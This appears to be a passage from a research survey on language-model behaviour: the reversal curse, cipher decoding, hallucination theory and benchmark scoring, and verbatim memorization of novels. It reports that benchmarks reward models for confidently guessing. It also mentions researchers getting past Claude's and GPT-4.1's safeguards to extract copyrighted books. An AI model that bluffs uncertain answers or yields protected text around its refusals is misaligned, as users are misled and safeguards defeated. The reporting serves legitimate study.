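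The team also looked for the effect in facts about real people. They asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79 per cent of the time. For instance, it correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother. They then gave it the parent from each of the 1,573 parent-child pairs it had identified and asked for the child. GPT-4 got 33 per cent right, even though the team counted a question as answered if any of ten attempts was correct.

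This second experiment is less conclusive because outsiders don't know how often GPT-4's training text stated each fact in each order, and because post-training may have taught the model to withhold information about private individuals. Post-training can't be the whole explanation, though, since the Llama base models, which had none, showed a similar gap.

The likely cause is the left-to-right training objective. A sentence that begins with Daphne Barrington's name trains the model to predict the film from the name. The loss for that sentence doesn't reward predicting the name from the film, so the parameter update may not make that any easier. Berglund's team offered this explanation only as a sketch, but other work supports it. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) found that BERT, an older model that learns to fill in missing words from the text on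 both sides, does not have the problem. This evidence is only suggestive, because BERT differs from the GPT models in other ways too. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also attributes the problem partly to the training objective.

The reversal curse applies to facts that a model has stored in its parameters. When the statement is in the prompt, models can reverse it. Large training sets hide the problem for well-known facts, which they state in both orders, but not for obscure ones. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem persists even after trillions of tokens because word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which a few items occur very often and most occur rarely.

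Their remedy is to train on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. Models trained this way did far better on reversed questions than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. They also did better on standard tasks than ordinary models when both had the same amount of text and only they were trained on it in both directions. Developers can therefore reduce this weakness without losing the model's ability to recall facts in the usual order, but training on all of the text in both directions takes extra computation.

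### What reasoning models changed

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their earlier tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. The gap in scores between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared. GPT-4 had scored 76 per cent at joining the first letters of words and 3 per cent at joining the second letters, while o1 scored 100 and 99.9 per cent.

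In the cipher task, o1's accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was, ranging from 92 per cent for the most likely sentences to 47 per cent for the least likely. Both figures are well above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is about as large as it was for GPT-4.

The near-perfect scores on rare tasks could also have hidden a remaining effect, so the team made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list more accurately in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded likely sentences equally well with shifts of 12 and 13, but decoded less likely sentences better with 13. It also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely. It used far more for second letters than for first letters, although its accuracy on the two was practically equal, so the rarer task still required more computation.

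Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, had GPT-4o decode 25 English texts and 25 strings of nonsense words at each of several shifts. With a shift of 3, it got all the English texts right but only 28 per cent of the nonsense strings. With a shift of 9, it got 68 per cent of the English texts and 32 per cent of the nonsense strings right.

Musawi and Lu attribute the gap to memorization, since the model may have seen the coded forms of common words during training. A prior that favours real words would produce a similar gap, so these scores are consistent with either explanation. It is less likely that the model didn't know the rule, because in other versions of the test GPT-4o almost always wrote out a correct table of letter substitutions, and every program it wrote for the task worked, even when its own answer was wrong.

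The reasoning models in the study provide more direct evidence of a prior. QwQ-32B often rejected its own decoding of the nonsense texts because the result did not look like English, and it reached the token limit without answering. DeepSeek-R1 raised the same objection when Musawi and Lu gave it a single nonsense message to decode, though it eventually answered correctly. Memorization doesn't explain why a model would produce the correct decoding and then treat it as a likely mistake, though it might explain a failure to produce one.

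*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) set models the harder task of working out the cipher from three examples. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 45 per cent of the problems. Models frequently replaced a word with a synonym, a mistake that can't come from miscounting letters. They seem to have decoded part of the message and guessed the rest from its meaning. To test this, the researchers added noise to the 40 most predictable texts so that guessing from context would no longer work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 59 to 25 per cent.

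The newest models in these two studies date from early 2025, and models from late 2026 are far more capable. It is uncertain how strongly the likelihood of an answer still affects the newer models.

### Historical ciphers in 2026

Current models can solve much harder ciphers than these. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report, describes how Carter Church, an engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. The letter gives the positions of French and allied troops in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. It had sat unread in an online archive, and the model broke the cipher in six hours. Church needed to know very little about codebreaking or the period. Other people have solved dozens more ciphers with general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

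The pull towards likely text is mostly an advantage in this kind of work, so these successes don't show that it has gone. A correctly decoded letter is likely text, while a wrong key produces gibberish, so a system that is good at judging how plausible a text is can recognize when it is getting closer. Human codebreakers have long relied on the same principle. The models can also try many more possibilities than a person would, and they probably use programs to make the substitutions exactly. Church told AFP that AI mostly brings "persistence". After Claude Fable 5.1 reportedly solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes, the security expert Bruce Schneier made a similar point in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026), writing that AI is good at problems that involve a lot of searching and testing.

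A reader's comment on Schneier's post links to a claimed refutation of that solution. Whoever is right, the shorter a message is, the more keys will turn it into something readable, so a model may settle on a fluent text that the writer never wrote. The historian Benjamin Breen has used GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to decode letters from the 17th century. Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, lists the conditions in which such models do best, and the most important is that someone can clearly prove or disprove a proposed solution.

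Church had his solution checked by Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers. Tomokiyo said in October 2026 that people using AI had solved most of the ciphers on the list since mid-September. He told AFP that some of the rest may remain unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to help a model solve them.

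## Birthdays, one-off facts and invented answers

In May 2025 four researchers, three of them at OpenAI, asked a chatbot for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai. The chatbot ran on DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, and they told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as Kalai was born in the autumn.

In the cipher tests, GPT-4 tended to replace an unlikely word with a more likely one. That tendency can't explain much about invented birthdays, because hardly any birthday is much more likely than another. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued that pretraining leads to errors of this kind even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that the tests developers use to compare models then reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes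 hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revised the argument for the journal *Nature* and added an experiment.

### Writing text and judging it

The argument about pretraining compares two tasks, writing valid text and telling valid text from invalid. Any language model can do the second task by classing a text as valid if it assigns the text a probability above a cut-off, and as invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model that misclassifies many texts this way must also write many errors, as long as its probabilities roughly match those of the training text.

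They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. Half of the judge's test consists of valid texts, in the same proportions as in the training text, and the other half consists of random errors. The cut-off is 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_iiv (for "is it valid?") is the share of the test that the judge gets wrong. The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all texts above the cut-off and their total probability in the training distribution. For a model that answers questions, |V|/|E|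 becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the judge can be wrong. It may accept an error, which the model writes with a probability of more than 1/|E|. That text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The judge may also reject valid texts because they fall below the cut-off. If δ is small, the model gives texts below the cut-off about as much total probability as the training distribution does. There are at most |V| valid texts among them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid texts can take up only |V|/|E| of that total and the rest must go to errors.

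Suppose a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text and the model has to give a date. Nothing in the text favours any of the 365 dates, so the model gives each a probability of 1/365. One date is right and 364 are wrong, which puts the cut-off at 1/364. Every date's probability is below the cut-off, so the judge rejects them all, including the right one, and gets half of its test wrong. Since no date's probability is above the cut-off, δ is zero. The bound is then 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.73 per cent. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73 per cent.

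A model with a small δ is calibrated in a weak sense. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain. Pretraining tends to make δ small because it lowers the cross-entropy loss. If the texts above the cut-off had too much probability in total, scaling down all their probabilities would lower this loss, and δ is exactly the slope of the loss under this rescaling. This account fits OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning. But OpenAI used multiple-choice questions, where the model only picks a letter from A to D, so the finding is weaker evidence about free-text answers.

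### Facts that appear only once

Researchers can't easily measure err_iiv for a large model, but for facts that follow no pattern, they can replace it with something they can count. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already done this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), for a simpler setting without questions or the option of saying "I don't know", both of which the later work covers.

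The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If you remove a random example from the data, its fact will be missing from the rest exactly when it appeared only once. The singleton rate is therefore a good estimate of the chance that one more example would contain a fact the data lacks. This method of estimating what is missing goes back to Alan Turing.

If 20 per cent of the statements about birthdays in the training text are one-offs, then about 20 per cent of further statements would concern people whose birthdays the text never gives. A model that imitates the text gives dates for these people as often as the text would, and nearly all of those dates are wrong. It should therefore be wrong about at least 20 per cent of birthdays. The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent, has some correction terms:

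err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, |E| is 364, so 2/|E| is about half a percentage point. The next term is 12 points for a million examples and half a point for a billion. With a billion examples and perfect calibration, the 20 per cent falls to 19 per cent.

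The errors can fall entirely on people whose birthdays never appear in the training text. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated model that comes very close to the bound. It has memorized every birthday in the text, including those that appear once, and it picks dates at random for everyone else. Real models also fail to store many facts they have seen only once, so their error rates may be higher.

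Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem, because a calibrated model gives that answer only as often as it appears in the text. People who don't know a stranger's birthday rarely write that they don't know it.

### Why the same model can spell

Large models rarely misspell a word or leave a bracket open. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the research, uses photographs of pets to explain why they make some kinds of error and not others. With enough labelled photographs, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs. If the labels give each pet's birthday instead, no program will do well, because nothing in the picture indicates the date. Spelling is like telling cats from dogs, because the same patterns recur in millions of documents. A judge can therefore separate valid spellings from invalid ones, so err_iiv is close to zero and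 the bound no longer requires any errors. Models also rarely get a country's capital wrong because, although capitals follow no pattern, the training text repeats them many times.

A model can learn the wording of a sentence about someone's birthday from every other sentence about a birthday, but it can learn the date only from text about that person. Training therefore lowers the loss by making the wording nearly certain and spreading the probability over many dates. The software then picks one of these dates, and the reader sees the invented date in a fluent sentence, with no sign that the model gave hundreds of others a similar probability.

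The singleton rate doesn't explain every invented answer. Models have been notorious for inventing references to books and articles, yet few of these references should be one-offs, because authors and publishers mention each work in many places. In their 2023 paper, Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for these errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be at fault, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Counting letters is a clearer case of a faulty model. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled out the word and counted correctly. The general bound also covers such errors, but it doesn't show why the model could not tell a right answer from a wrong one.

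### Grading that rewards a guess

The bound applies to base models, and post-training could in principle teach a model to decline to answer whenever it would otherwise guess. This has worked only partly. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for, and all three gave wrong answers. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

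Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on how developers test their models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A random guess at a birthday then scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Under this scoring, abstaining is never a model's best choice, however unsure it is. The team examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades answers to real users' questions on a scale of 1 to 10, but its instructions seem to rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

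Scoring models by accuracy alone can make a less reliable model look better. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, although it made more than three times as many errors.

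Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives. They did not train otherwise identical models under different grading schemes, so they have not shown how much of the problem comes from benchmarks. It is easier to see how a training reward of this kind would have the same effect. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used such a reward for mathematics problems, so "I don't know" could never earn more than a wild guess.

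A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining the better strategy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. A model that is right with probability q scores q − (1 − q)L points on average if it answers. This is more than zero only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). The examiner can set L = t/(1 − t) to make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t. A threshold of 50 per cent requires a penalty of 1 point, 75 per cent requires 3, and 90 per cent requires 9. An answer that is 60 per cent likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average under a penalty of 1, but loses 0.6 under a penalty of 3.

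Examiners have deducted marks for wrong answers for decades, including in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, an approach they call an open rubric. A wrong guess about what an acronym stands for does less harm than a wrong figure for how much weight a lift can carry, so the penalty should vary, and a model can't infer it unless the question states it.

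### The open-rubric experiment

To see how scoring affects the case for a remedy, Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models on SimpleQA in February 2026, with and without a simple check against hallucination. The model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained. The arrows show how the average score per question changed when the team added the check:

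| Model | Scoring not stated, no penalty | Scoring not stated, penalty of 1 | Scoring stated, no penalty | Scoring stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

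The difference between the first two columns of scores is the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the check reduced that share from 44 to 14 per cent but also lowered accuracy by 7 points. The check raised all four models' scores under an open rubric, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it for every model.

Much of this change comes from the penalty itself, not from telling the model about it. The check already won in the second column, where the model received only the question. The check also worked differently when the scoring was stated and had no penalty, because the instructions then ruled out abstaining and the model picked the better of its two answers instead. Stating the scoring did affect behaviour, though. When the team told GPT-5-mini that errors carried no penalty, it stopped abstaining almost entirely and its accuracy rose from 16.0 to 21.8 per cent,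 slightly above o4-mini's 20.2 per cent under the same instruction.

Stating the penalty alone did not prevent overconfidence. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. The experiment tested only finished models, and it is not yet known how much a model would improve if developers trained it under open rubrics.

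### Does the argument make hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues disagree with writers who have concluded from results like these that hallucination can never be eliminated. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors. It escapes the bound because it imitates text poorly, which makes δ large. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* proves that every model gets some question wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that such questions exist but argues that errors on them can become too rare to matter.

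But giving up calibration is not enough to avoid errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, traced the problem to "innovation", the probability that a model produces statements absent from its training data. A calibrated model that lacks many facts has to innovate, and a model that innovates will very likely hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone doesn't change this. A model can still answer "I don't know" without innovating, since that sentence is certainly in the training text.

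Their proof, like the original one by Kalai and Vempala, assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for sums, because a model that has learned to add can produce correct sums it has never seen. The result therefore doesn't show that models must make things up in order to say anything new. The proofs also make two less important assumptions, that the training text has no errors and that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect models to make more errors where these assumptions fail.

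Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the predicted relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on facts about films. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to 50 per cent. This is half the increase that the share of one-off facts alone would suggest, but miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration from that share.

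They then fine-tuned small neural networks on invented biographies and deliberately made them miscalibrated. In T5-Small, repeating 5 per cent of the examples ten times towards the end of training reduced hallucination by about 40 per cent. Accuracy on direct questions stayed the same, but without the repetition it kept improving slowly. The repetition probably shifted probability from uncertain facts to the repeated ones. This remedy may not work for current chatbots. Two versions of GPT-2, which are closer to those chatbots in design, hallucinated more when the repetition came at the end of training and only 8 to 10 per cent less when it came at the start. A model may also bring up the repeated facts too often.

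A more practical objection to abstention is that models may be unable to separate their true answers perfectly from their false ones, as *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) conjectures. If so, a model that abstains often enough to avoid errors will also withhold many correct answers. The paper argues that most improvements on factual questions have come from models storing more facts, not from getting better at recognizing what they lack.

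GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA give a rough idea of the size of this problem. When the model was free to abstain, 43 per cent of the answers it gave were correct. When the instructions did not allow it to abstain, it answered about a further 62 per cent of the questions. The share of all questions it got right rose by 5.8 percentage points, so only about 9 per cent of the extra answers were correct. The model was therefore much better than chance at choosing when to abstain, but more than half of the answers it chose to give were still wrong.

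*Hallucinations Undermine Trust* proposes that a model should state its answer with as much doubt as its own probabilities imply, instead of having to choose between answering and abstaining. A guess presented as a guess would then not count as a hallucination. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to train models to express doubt this way. Kalai and colleagues accept that their division of responses into correct, wrong and abstaining is too simple for real conversations, and that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be before it answers.

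### Knowledge and abstention in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, maintains a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without web search or other tools, and the instructions tell them to abstain if they are not confident. With c correct answers, p partly correct ones, i incorrect ones and a abstentions, the two main measures are:

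net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50 per cent confident. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to get right, not among all the answers it gave.

In November 2025 only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that always abstained, and so scored zero, would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39 per cent, but gave wrong answers to 81 per cent of the remaining questions. Those wrong answers made up 49 per cent of all questions, giving it a net score of about −10. Artificial Analysis later listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, with 33.

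The benchmark has also replaced some tests that measure only accuracy. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the company added AA-Omniscience to version 4.0 of its overall index and removed three tests, including MMLU-Pro, one of the ten benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined. The company seems to have done this mainly because models had nearly mastered the old tests, but the change moves the incentives in the direction Kalai and colleagues recommend.

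Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the first version. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79 per cent and a net score of 67. The difference between the two figures means that it answers 12 per cent of all questions wrongly. It fails to get 21 per cent right, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57 per cent. (Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51 to 63 per cent.)

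By the same calculation, Claude 4.1 Opus, the leader a year earlier, answered 31 per cent of all questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of 49 per cent. The newer model's share of wrong answers is less than half as large, but it is no more likely to abstain when it lacks the answer. The comparison is rough because the two versions of the test contain different questions, but it fits the view that recent progress has come mainly from storing more facts.

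Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have a hallucination rate of only 4 per cent, so a model can learn to avoid nearly all such errors. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest rate, at 8 per cent. This supports OpenAI's point that a model doesn't need to be large to recognize the limits of its knowledge.

The Gemini models give fewer correct answers than Claude Fable 5.2. Different settings of the Claude model hold the top three places, and the lowest of these has a net score of 64, so the Gemini models can score at most 64. Since their hallucination rate is 4 per cent, their accuracy can be at most about 66 per cent. Some of the gap may come from correct answers they withheld, and some from facts they never stored.

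Which model is better depends on how serious an error is. If a Gemini 4 model answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly, it would be wrong on 1.6 per cent and have a net score of about 58, well below Claude's 67. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, the Gemini model would score 55 and Claude 43, provided neither model changed its behaviour.

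## Novels recited from memory

A language model may be able to recall a whole novel. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and collected what the models wrote next. They recovered 95.8 per cent of the novel nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. They first had to overcome the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1.

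The score counts only long passages. A program looks for runs of identical words that occur in the same order in the novel and in the model's output. It joins runs that are no more than two words apart and discards any that are still shorter than 20 words. It then joins the rest across gaps of up to ten words and keeps only passages with at least 100 matching words. The score is the number of matching words in these passages divided by the length of the book. Retelling the story in different words does not count, so GPT-4.1 scored zero for *A Game of Thrones* even though it wrote scenes with the right characters and much the same events. A low score can still represent a lot of text. GPT-4.1's score of 4.0 per cent for the Harry Potter novel represents about 3,200 words.

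The team tried only 13 books, mostly ones that an earlier study had found in another model, and most runs recovered 10 per cent or less, so these results don't show that models have memorized most books. Claude produced more than 94 per cent of each of four books: the Harry Potter novel, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The scores can't be used to rank the models, because the settings differed between models and each figure comes from a single run, usually the most successful one. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its score is a poor measure of how much of the novel it has stored. As a check, the team tried a novel published in July 2025, after the training data of all four models ended, and recovered nothing.

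### The 50-token test

Researchers use the term "extraction" for getting a model to output text it has memorized from its training data. The standard test is simpler than the one for whole novels and works best on base models, which continue whatever text they are given. The tester takes a 100-token passage from the training data, gives the model the first 50 tokens (about 38 words of English prose), and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

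A model is unlikely to reproduce a 50-token passage exactly by good guessing, because the probabilities of the individual tokens multiply. If it gives each correct token a probability of 90 per cent, its chance of producing all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. To reproduce the passage reliably, it must give nearly every correct token a probability close to 100 per cent.

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, used a version of this test to find out what makes memorization more likely. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on passages from the models' own training text. Three things mattered:

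- **Duplication.** The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training text, but often reproduced those that occurred hundreds of times.
- **Model size.** A tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of passages that a model could complete by 19 percentage points.
- **Length of the prompt.** The largest model completed 33 per cent of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65 per cent after one of 450.

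In each case, the share grew roughly with the logarithm of the quantity, so going from 10 copies to 100 raised it about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The percentages are high because the team chose many passages that were repeated in the training text. The team estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1 per cent of the whole training text.

Larger models also predict unseen text better, which might have explained the effect of size. To check this, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different text. A GPT-2 model completed about 6 per cent of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 per cent. Most of what GPT-Neo reproduced was therefore memorized. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports the same logarithmic effects of duplication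 and size.

Duplication makes memorization more likely because each repetition of a passage adjusts the model's parameters towards predicting it. If a passage appears hundreds of times, storing its exact wording may be the most efficient way for a sufficiently large model to lower the loss on it.

The test misses some memorized text because it requires an exact match. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) found that Ai2's OLMo 2 32B could reproduce 1.42 per cent of a sample of Wikipedia passages exactly, and 2.57 per cent when small differences were allowed.

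### Which books a model stores

An average over the whole training text can hide large differences between individual works, so Cooper, Lemley and colleagues examined 200 books separately in 14 models whose parameters anyone can download, in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They moved a window of 100 tokens through each book, ten characters at a time, which gave about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. For each window, they calculated the probability that the model would continue the first 50 tokens with exactly the next 50.

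A passage counted as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1 per cent. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because reaching it requires an average probability of about 87 per cent for each token.

Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, either in whole or in part. Llama 3.1 70B, however, had memorized *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. It generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter novel when given the book's first few words.

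Cooper's team says that researchers do not fully understand why models memorize some texts and not others. Duplication is plausibly part of the explanation, because a famous novel probably appears in the training text repeatedly, in full copies and in quotations on thousands of web pages.

### How much a model can hold

A model can't memorize everything it reads because its parameters hold a limited amount of information. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) measured this limit by training small models on random sequences. Random text has no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can predict it only by storing it.

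Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, each token takes 11 bits to specify and the whole sequence takes 704. A trained model can encode the sequence in fewer bits, because a token it gives probability p takes only −log₂ p bits. If the model gives each correct token a probability of one half, the sequence takes 64 bits instead of 704, and the model must have stored the other 640.

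As the researchers added sequences, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters could therefore hold about 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Llama 3 8B, which is about that size, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its capacity is about 0.002 bits per token of training text.

A rough calculation shows that a large model has room to store a few famous books verbatim, but no more than a tiny fraction of its training text. The first Harry Potter novel has about 80,000 words, or 105,000 tokens. A good model can already predict much of the wording from its general knowledge of English, so it needs to store only the information that pins down the exact text. This takes 2.8 bits per token at a loss of 1.97 nats per token, the figure that the scaling formula with its corrected constants gives for Chinchilla. The whole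 novel then takes about 300,000 bits, or 37 kilobytes. An 8-billion-parameter model that stored nothing else would have room for nearly 100,000 such novels, which would make up less than 0.1 per cent of its training text.

The figure of 3.6 bits comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying it to a model with 8 billion means extrapolating by a factor of 400. The figure also depends on what the model has to store. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained small models on between 45 and 49,920 invented facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France". For each number of facts, they looked for the narrowest network that could learn them all. A network's width is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. The width needed rose only with the logarithm of the number of facts, and 4,617 parameters in the body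 of the network were enough for 49,920 facts.

The logarithmic result seems to suggest that models can store far more than Morris's team estimated, but it may not carry over to a real model, which has a fixed vocabulary. In the tests, each person or place in the invented facts had its own token, so the table that holds the numbers for every token grew along with the facts. In the largest test, this table contained 99 per cent of all the parameters. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, capacity levelled off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model would hold about 2 gigabytes. When they kept the number of facts at 9,216 but cut the vocabulary from 9,217 tokens to 208, the width needed rose from 6 to about 46.

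Models also use more of their capacity when facts are repeated more often in training. Basareh's team cites earlier experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, in which models stored about 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit after training on it 100 times.

Morris and colleagues also separated memorization from generalization, because a model that correctly completes a sum may have learned to add without storing that sum. They counted as "unintended memorization" only the information about a passage that a reference model, which had learned the general patterns of the text, could not supply. On real text, small models stored individual passages until they reached their capacity. When trained on still more text, they stored less about each passage and got better at predicting text they hadn't seen.

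Models trained on the largest datasets, from which the researchers had removed every duplicate, completed unseen passages about as often as passages from training. Morris's team concluded that all the remaining apparent extraction was due to generalization. Generalization can't explain how Llama 3.1 70B produces an entire novel, but the result fits the finding that models rarely reproduce text they have seen only once.

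### Why rare examples are worth storing

If memorization only caused leaks, developers could try to suppress it altogether. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that this would make models less accurate. His argument concerns classifiers, programs that assign labels such as "bird" or "bus" to their inputs. He defined how strongly a classifier has memorized the label of a training example as the difference between two probabilities:

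memorization = P(correct label | trained with the example) − P(correct label | trained without it)

The value is close to 1 if the classifier gets the example right only because it saw that example in training.

Suppose a program learns to label pictures from a collection of n photographs, and only one of them shows a certain kind of bird from below. That picture may be an oddity that will never recur, in which case storing its label is useless. But pictures like it may make up one in every n photographs, and then storing the label will help with future pictures. A single example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. If there are many such rare kinds of picture, the program will label new pictures most accurately if it stores the labels of all the one-off examples, including the useless ones.

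Feldman calculated how much a classifier's error rate rises if it doesn't memorize, using 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17 per cent of the examples are the only one of their kind. Each of these that the classifier gets wrong adds about 0.47/n to its error rate on new data, where n is the number of training examples. If it guesses among ten labels, it gets nine-tenths of them wrong, which adds 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points. The best possible classifier has an error rate of about 15 per cent in this setting, so not memorizing would raise errors by nearly half.

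Later experiments support the theory for images and, beginning with *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022), for language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorized rare examples can also help a model combine features in new ways. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical data.

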